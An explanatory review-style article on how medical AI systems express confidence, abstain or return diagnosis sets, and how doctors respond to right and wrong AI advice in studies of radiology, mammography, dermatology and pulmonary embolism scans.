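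Sample size partly explains the missing guarantee at 5%. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs 59 answers in a row without a mistake, and more if it tries many cut-offs. So the missing guarantee doesn't prove that every group of confident answers had an error rate above 5%. Results also varied between models. After local training, InternVL3.5, the most accurate model on SLAKE, could answer 70% of its questions within the 20% tolerance, while LLaVA could answer none.

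AUROC was a poor guide to coverage, the share of answers a system could safely accept. On SLAKE, a simple classifier that used only the wording of the question had an AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and its coverage was 13.3%. Adding the score from a probe raised the AUROC to 0.81 and the coverage to 29.2%. AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, including pairs far below any cut-off a hospital would use, so it can rise only slightly even when the ranking of the highest-scoring answers improves a lot.

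Better calibration doesn't necessarily help either. Platt scaling can give a hospital an accurate estimate of a model's error rate, but it keeps the model's answers in the same order, so the hospital can't accept more answers at that error rate than before. Rescaling did help somewhat when Khanmohammadi and colleagues pooled the five models, because it changed how one model's answers ranked against another's.

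The classifier given only the question ranked answers better than any of the probes trained on everyday photographs. Confidence can therefore look informative because it reflects which kinds of question a model usually gets right, even if it reflects little about the patient's image. None of the trained probes gave lower confidence when a model gave the same answer for a medical image as for three unrelated pictures.

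These were open models answering test questions, and another AI model marked most of the free-text answers, so the coverage figures don't transfer to a hospital using a stronger system. The hospital still has to test locally, because the guarantee applies only to new questions like those used to set the cut-off. If it changes its scanner or its mix of patients, it has to test again.

A more accurate model may still be less suited to selective answering. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a pilot study of six models reading brain MRI scans, found that they answered almost everything and that the most accurate model was the most overconfident when it was wrong. Medically trained models detected tumors better, but their stated confidence was no more reliable.

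### RadLE 2.0

Most medical benchmarks give a model no reason to abstain. In the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), models were even told to leave out any statement of uncertainty. Radiologists scored 83% on its 50 difficult cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the five AI models tested, 30% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% in three further runs (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

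The same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, released RadLE 2.0 in July 2026. It has 200 cases, and for each one a model must either give an answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

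Of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro named the most diagnoses correctly, almost as many as the radiologists, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a person. The developers found that several models would have scored much higher by abstaining more often. Abstaining too rarely was most pronounced among open models and those trained for medicine, which tried to answer nearly every case.

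A maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases means 10 points per case. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for a fully confident answer is

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

When *p* is above 50%, the expected score for answering is above zero, so answering beats abstaining. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence would need to get about 138 right to score 758, and about 149 right to match the radiologists.

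Whether the test rewards a model for stating its true confidence depends on the points at the lower confidence levels, but The Decoder describes only the points at high confidence. Suppose that at the lower levels, too, a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 2 points by staking all 10, but only 1 point by staking 5. It would score best by claiming full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so the rule would not be a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

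A rule can avoid this by making the penalty at lower confidence smaller than the reward. If an answer given with middling confidence earned 6 points when right and lost 2 when wrong, its average score would be 8p − 2, where p is the chance of being right. A model would then score best by abstaining when p is below 25%, reporting middling confidence from 25% to 67%, and reporting full confidence only above that. At 60%, it would average 2.8 points by reporting middling confidence and 2 by exaggerating to full confidence.

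Equal rewards and penalties also imply that a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but a hospital would have to choose its own values. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* uses very different values for a related decision, whether to flag a patient for prompt attention. The penalty is 7 points for missing a serious illness and 1 point for flagging a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the illness is serious and the flag names the right danger, the flag is worth raising when 7 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 12.5%.

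This second test includes newer models and uses 900 synthetic patients described in text. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5 out of 100, but the test could not reliably rank it above several others, including GPT-6 Astra. Flagging every patient and always naming the right danger would score 42.7, so the best models were much more useful than a system that passes everyone to a doctor. However, the synthetic patients came from a public dataset, and the test's developer sells clinical software. The results are also weak evidence of how the models would perform on images, where RadLE found the confident errors.

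### When none of the answers is right

A model should also abstain when the right diagnosis isn't among its options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 17 language models on this by replacing the right answer in medical multiple-choice questions with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The questions came from two exam-style collections and from difficult real cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

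On the journal's cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between three wrong diagnoses and a fourth option. It chose the fourth option about half the time when that option was "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random would give 25%. In the remaining cases, GPT-5.2 picked a disease the patient didn't have. GPT-4o, an older model, chose "None of the Above" in 30% of cases.

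As Guo and colleagues increased the number of wrong options from one to three, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on questions that did include the right answer. Surprisingly, adding "I don't know" to the list made models choose wrong diagnoses more often. Telling models to reason step by step raised abstention by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on the journal's cases and 8.5 points on one set of exam questions.

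Part of this may come from training. Exam questions nearly always include the right answer, so a model trained on many of them may learn to treat "None of the Above" as unlikely. "I don't know" is also an odd reply for a model that has correctly ruled out every option, which could explain some of the fall from 50% to 25%. Whatever the cause, a model that did the same in practice would name a wrong disease for a patient whose disease isn't on the list.

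Guo and colleagues call the difference between accuracy and abstention the humility deficit, and found that it generally grew with model size. The deficit can grow because accuracy improves while abstention stays the same, so its growth alone doesn't show that larger models are more reckless. GPT-5.2 abstained more than GPT-4o. The firmer finding is that models improved more at choosing the right answer than at noticing when it was missing. All 17 models are now old, so the exact rates are out of date.

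A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will abstain just because it is allowed to. The hospital can instead use cases with known diagnoses to set a cut-off outside the model. It could also let the system ask for missing information. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* proposes more options than answering or refusing, after tests in which four medical models gave confident wrong answers to corrupted images, corrupted text and images paired with the wrong text.

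### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one answer and none, a system can return a set of diagnoses, with more of them when the case is harder. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the set so that it contains the right diagnosis at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores every diagnosis on a fixed list, even if the scores are badly calibrated. One common version has four steps:

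1. Collect *n* past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data the developers did not use to train the model. This is the calibration sample.
2. For each patient, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high value means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest. For a target of 90%, take the value in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
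4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past patients, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th value is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 8%. For a new patient with chest pain, the model might give 60% to a heart attack, 25% to acid reflux, 9% to pulmonary embolism, 5% to muscle pain and 1% to a torn aorta. The set would then contain the first three.

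If the new patient is like the 99 earlier ones, the new patient's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the values are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set includes the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the diagnoses the model gives 60% confidence are not correct 60% of the time.

The argument requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. Differences between hospitals break this assumption as easily as they break calibration. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and 45% of those with rare ones. If 10% of patients have rare diseases, the overall rate is 90%. At a referral hospital where 40% have rare diseases, the rate falls to 75% with the same model and cut-off.

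Even where the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all patients. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a torn aorta, the sets could leave out that diagnosis for all ten and still meet the target. A hospital can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off from only patients with torn aortas. It needs at least 19 such patients to promise 95%, and at least 99 to promise 99%. With so few cases, the cut-off may have to be very low, which would put a torn aorta on the list for many patients who don't have one.

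The average also covers sets of every size. Suppose 600 patients get a single diagnosis, which is right for 504 of them, and 400 get longer sets, which contain the right diagnosis for 396. The overall rate is 90%, but the single diagnoses are right only 84% of the time. A hospital that let the system answer alone whenever the set had one diagnosis would see more errors than the 10% it might expect. To use conformal sets for selective answering, it would have to measure the error rate of single diagnoses separately.

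A higher target makes the sets larger. At 99%, the cut-off for the patient with chest pain is based on the most surprising of the 99 earlier cases. If that value is 0.995, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.5%, which is all five. The guarantee holds, but the set doesn't help the doctor decide which disease to look for. A weak model can meet any target by producing large sets, so their size matters as much as how often they contain the correct diagnosis.

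Language models add a difficulty because they write their own lists, which may leave out the right diagnosis. In the emergency-department experiment, o1's five diagnoses at triage included the right one, or something very close, for 67% of patients. No cut-off applied to those lists could raise that rate to 90%. The system would first need to list more candidates or include an option such as "none of these" that sends the patient to a doctor.

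### One radiologist or two

A hospital can also have a doctor look at every case and use the score to decide how much human attention each one gets. The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Under standard practice, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the program also helped them detect suspicious areas.

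The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The main concern was that fewer readings would mean more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*).

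HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial concluded that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which is enough to justify using it to save radiologists' time.

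Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less screen reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. If standard practice takes two readings per mammogram, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12, so about one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were no more likely to have a false alarm. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% without it, according to epocrates. Since the interval cancers differed so little, most of that gain must have come from finding more cancers at screening. A later round may have caught some of those cancers in time, or they may never have caused harm. The trial also can't separate the effects of the risk score and the help with detection, because the same women's mammograms had both.

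The program did not need calibrated probabilities to choose which eighth of the mammograms got a second reader, because that choice depends only on the order of their scores. A clinic can set the cut-off based on how many second readings its radiologists have time for. If a new X-ray machine pushed all the scores up, the clinic would notice within days, because the number of second readings would rise.

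A wrongly low score also did limited harm, because a radiologist still read the mammogram. Before letting a program clear low-scoring mammograms by itself, a clinic would need to know how many women below the cut-off actually had cancer, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose the program cleared the lowest-scoring half of 100,000 mammograms. It would miss 10 cancers if 0.02% of the women in that half had cancer, and 50 if 0.1% did. The order of the scores could be identical in both cases.

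## How doctors respond to right and wrong advice from a machine

Having a doctor check a program's output protects patients only if the doctor notices when it is wrong. The program also helps little if the doctor overrules it when it is right. The table shows the four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
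| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A doctor who accepts everything will follow all the right advice but doesn't meet this definition, because they will follow the wrong advice too.

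Automation bias, or trusting a machine over one's own information, is one cause of over-reliance. But if a doctor follows wrong advice that nothing in the case contradicts, the mistake is due to bad luck rather than automation bias.

### How an average hides both errors

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients alone and gets 70 right. A program then gives advice that is right for 20 of the 30 patients the doctor got wrong, and wrong for 10 of the 70 the doctor got right. The doctor switches to the right diagnosis for 8 of the 20 and to a wrong one for 6 of the 10. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 72%, because the doctor rejects helpful advice 12 times and follows harmful advice 6 times. A doctor who followed the advice only when it was right would get 90 right.

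Two rates measure these errors separately. The correction rate is the share of the doctor's initial mistakes that they correct when the advice is right, here 8 out of 20 (40%). The resistance rate is the share of the doctor's initial right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong, here 4 out of 10 (40%). Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, which some of the best-known studies did not record.

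### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Consulting GPT-4o's diagnoses was optional. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

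The physicians who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The first diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given some wrong advice and in 90.5% in the other group.

These results don't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because no group worked without AI. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes only two groups. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, and those were about as hard as the others, the physicians averaged about 62% on them and would have averaged about 85% with good advice. If they would have averaged 75% with no advice, for example, the wrong advice lowered their average by 13 points, and the other 10 points of the gap come from not having good advice. But if they would have averaged 62% with no advice, the wrong advice did no harm.

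Some harm is likely, since doctors without GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues scored 74%, though on different cases. It is also unclear whether the training helped, because all the participants had received it.

Researchers can fill this gap by withholding the advice in some cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each doctor worked through four to six difficult cases, with no advice on one chosen at random. Doctors picked the best treatment in 47.1% of the cases without advice. Without that baseline, a doctor who chose badly after wrong advice might seem to have been misled, even though many doctors would have chosen badly anyway.

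*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drop in accuracy. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

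| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have got 70%, which is better than either of the two less experienced groups did. The study is usually cited for over-reliance, and these groups did follow many wrong suggestions, but they also chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right.

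Like Qazi and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without advice, but radiologists working alone would very probably have got more than one in five of those 12 mammograms right, unless the images were exceptionally difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Radiologists might also lose trust in a system that was wrong 30% of the time once they learned how their patients had fared. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, and those errors would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

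*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This is direct evidence that wrong advice can make inexperienced readers perform worse than they would alone, though only a few readers took part.

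### Failing to learn that the advice is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total of 223 physicians, that tested whether doctors stop following bad advice once they see the results. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

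The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The right answer was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Right rating |
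|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels led a typical physician to give the working drug to ten fewer imaginary patients in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other group. This meant about five fewer recoveries.

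By following the labels, the physicians also changed the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 "high sensitivity" patients and saw 16 recover, but treated only 11 "low sensitivity" patients and saw 8 recover. The recovery rates were about the same, but someone who remembers the number of recoveries and not the rate will think the drug works better in the first group. The ratings fit this explanation, since physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients tended to rate it as more effective for them.

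In the table, the effect of the AI labels is only the difference of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. The physicians might have given the useless drug a high rating even without the labels, because people often believe in a useless treatment if most patients recover anyway.

Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this is a better defence of following the labels for the first few patients than of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In a hospital, outcomes arrive weeks later and differ for many reasons, so learning from them would be even harder.

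### Rejecting right advice

Dermatologists in a German study hardly used the AI's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 of them to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures.

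| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

When doctors were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

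The 86% resistance rate mostly reflects how rarely the dermatologists changed their minds, rather than good judgment. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, more often than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. The scoring may explain this odd result. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a small change could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a correction often required a large change.

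The scoring also hides partial corrections. A dermatologist who raised a malignant lesion's rating from 20 to 55 after seeing the AI's 80 would still count as wrong. However, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating on average, for example from 30 to 35 when the AI's rating was 80. They would therefore have shown under-reliance under any scoring rule.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

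Doctors can also take an AI's predictions into account and gain nothing from them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without probabilities from CheXpert, an image classifier. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert does not use, and judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

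The CheXpert AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between those and their own shrank by 18%, but their answers were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

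The average again combined opposite effects. The AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. A person who combined the evidence correctly could ignore an unhelpful prediction, so more information should never make them less accurate on average.

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

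odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

The likelihood ratio here is that of the AI's prediction. In Bayes' rule, the weight on that prediction (*b*) and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion (*d*) are both 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's prediction automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of disease, or odds of 1. The AI's prediction is independent evidence and is ten times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. The right odds are then 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or a probability of 9%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, the odds are 0.1^0.26 = 0.55, or a probability of 35%. The radiologist has moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough, and might order a scan the patient doesn't need.

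Underweighting the AI's predictions can't alone explain why some of them made radiologists less accurate, because it only makes a helpful change smaller. Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 80 | 80 | 50% |
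| AI gives 30% | 42 | 98 | 30% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow and AI gives 30% | 30 | 60 | 33% |

A radiologist sees the shadow and correctly estimates a 50% chance of disease. The AI then gives 30%, which is also well calibrated. Since only 10% of patients are ill, a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of (42 ÷ 100) ÷ (98 ÷ 900), or 3.9. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1 to 3.9, and the probability from 50% to 79%.

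The right answer is 33%. The AI gives most ill patients with a shadow a figure above 30%, so a figure of 30% is reassuring for a patient with a shadow. The radiologist should have lowered the estimate but raised it instead.

With a weight of 0.26 on the AI, the radiologist ends up at 59%, which is still wrong but much closer than 79%. Underweighting the AI here reduces the error from ignoring the overlap, so persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could make some of their decisions worse. A doctor can also give a machine too little weight in general and still be misled by it.

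The radiologists behaved much like the one in the example. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct use of Bayes' rule would have lowered them. The model in which radiologists make both mistakes fitted the data better than two alternatives that allowed for the overlap. But it describes average behavior, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

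Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This supports handing over cases, as in selective answering, instead of showing a doctor every score. But the conclusion depends on the AI being as good in the hospital as in the experiment. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and with a much more accurate classifier, radiologists' neglect of its predictions would do more harm and the choice of which cases they should read could change.

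### Lung-clot scans over five years

All of these experiments lasted a few hours or sessions, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists in an American hospital system. Of these, 62,915 were taken after the hospitals began using an AI system to look for clots. When the system detected one, it moved the scan up the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert.

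Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Only about 10% of the scans showed a clot, so a negative result was much more likely to be right than a positive one, and the difference in agreement isn't in itself a sign of bias. D-dimer is better at ruling out an embolism than at confirming it for the same reason.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilized.

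Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, grown used to deferring to it, or worried about being blamed for missing a clot that the AI had flagged.

A fall in the rejection rate isn't enough to tell whether radiologists have learned to recognize false alerts or simply defer more often. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are false. Radiologists who reject 30 of the 100 must be rejecting at least 20 real clots. If they then learn to recognize false alerts, they might reject all 10 of those and only 2 real clots. If they simply defer more often, they might reject 3 false alerts and 9 real clots. They reject 12 alerts in both cases, but in the second, seven patients without a clot would be diagnosed with one and probably given blood thinners.

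Other results from the hospitals don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards. If they had accepted 18 more of every 100 alerts and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen by about two percentage points between the first and second years. No such rise is visible, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could easily hide one. Death rates stayed about the same, though few deaths would depend on a disputed scan. Five of the eight hospital sites adopted the system later than the others, and the first year included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the patients and radiologists were not the same throughout.

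Some patients whose AI alert the radiologist had rejected had a second scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Some of the rejected alerts may therefore have been right, although a new clot could have formed between the scans. The percentages probably describe only about 26 patients, who weren't typical because they needed another scan.

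The radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive results and others almost none. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, but this may reflect low volume rather than blind deference. The median radiologist read only about five scans a month, and so would see about seven positive results a year. If 10% of positive results are false, there is nearly an even chance that all seven are right. Among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50%.

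To distinguish radiologists' learning from deference to the AI, researchers would need experts who hadn't seen the AI's result to independently diagnose a sample of the disputed scans. They could then calculate, for each year, how often radiologists rejected false alerts and how often they rejected alerts for real clots.

### Why the studies disagree

Some differences between studies may reflect how readily people follow advice rather than how well they judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of showing the same AI's advice, though it doesn't identify its participants as doctors. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed more of the right advice (77.4%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

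Doctors who follow an AI more often accept more of its right advice but also more of its wrong advice, just as lowering the cut-off on a blood test catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The AI in this study was right 75% of the time, so following it more often raised the share of good decisions from 62% to 67%. If it had been right only 40% of the time, the same change would have lowered the share slightly. The same trusting doctors can therefore appear to have good judgment in a study with an accurate AI and poor judgment in one with many planted errors.

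Experience seems to make doctors less willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the mammography and aneurysm studies, experienced readers were harder to mislead. More experienced dermatologists resisted wrong advice slightly better but also made less use of right advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

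The pattern has exceptions. Experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists rejected the lung-clot alerts. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had AI. So even experienced doctors will sometimes use good advice on a task they find hard.

The task matters too, because a doctor can resist wrong advice only if something else points to the right answer. A dermatologist can look at the lesion again, but the physicians treating an invented disease had only the AI's labels and the outcomes. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. One reason may be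 that plausible-sounding recommendations were hard to check.

Language models add explanations and references, which can make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a correction rate of 64% and a resistance rate of 65%, so these physicians changed their minds far more often than the dermatologists did. When a citation seemed to support the model's answer, the correction rate was 77%, compared with 34% when it didn't, but the resistance rate was only 35%, compared with 92%. The physicians were much more willing to accept an answer that seemed supported, whether it was right or wrong. The study didn't assign the citations at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that had them.

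Doctors' responses could also depend on whether they have already seen the AI make mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which probably increased their trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians sometimes lost a great deal of trust after seeing an AI make mistakes, even when it performed as well overall as expected.

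The last difference is whether the doctors judged the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. The dermatologists had already given a rating when they saw the AI's, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. The doctors in the mammography and invented-disease experiments saw the AI's suggestion before answering.

Judging first can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians with the 64% correction rate had also answered alone first. Agarwal and colleagues tried both arrangements, with some radiologists reading all their cases without AI before reading them again with it, and found no evidence that the order affected accuracy. Unlike the dermatologists, however, those radiologists didn't see the AI's prediction right after committing to an answer. The timing was different again with the lung-clot system, whose alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist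 had opened the scan but often before they had finished the report.

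## Ways of showing confidence, and whether they improve decisions

A confidence display can make doctors trust a system more without improving their decisions, because extra trust helps patients when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on breast cancer screening in which high confidence scores raised clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores reduced their trust and slowed them down.

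*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty to people judging cases of possible skin cancer. Working alone, they were right 53% of the time. With the AI, they did better on every case it got right and worse on every case it got wrong. On two of the three cases the AI got wrong, more than half of the participants had been right before they saw its answer.

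### The one case in twenty

If a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 diagnoses a confidence of 95%, about 950 will be right and 50 wrong. The doctor sees the same score beside all 1,000, so it can't help identify the 50 that are wrong. In those cases, the high score could lead the doctor to stop investigating too soon.

Accepting all 1,000 diagnoses could still be the best policy. Suppose a doctor who sees no confidence score checks every diagnosis, corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones, and mistakenly changes 40 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 70 patients with a wrong diagnosis. If seeing the 95% score leads the doctor to accept every diagnosis, only 50 patients have a wrong one. Showing the score then improves decisions overall, although 20 of those 50 patients would otherwise have had their diagnosis corrected. But if the doctor would have mistakenly changed only 10 right diagnoses,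 checking would have left 40 errors, and showing the score would lead to 10 more.

A doctor may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose the system estimates from a patient's notes that the probability of a heart attack is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The doctor then finds a much weaker pulse in one arm, which is a sign of a torn aorta. If that sign is 20 times as common when the system's answer is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95, and the probability to 49%. The 95% was correct for patients with the same notes, but far too high for those who also have a weak pulse in one arm.

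### Words instead of numbers

A system can also express confidence in words such as "likely" or "possible", but people differ widely in what probability they take each word to mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked colleagues what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

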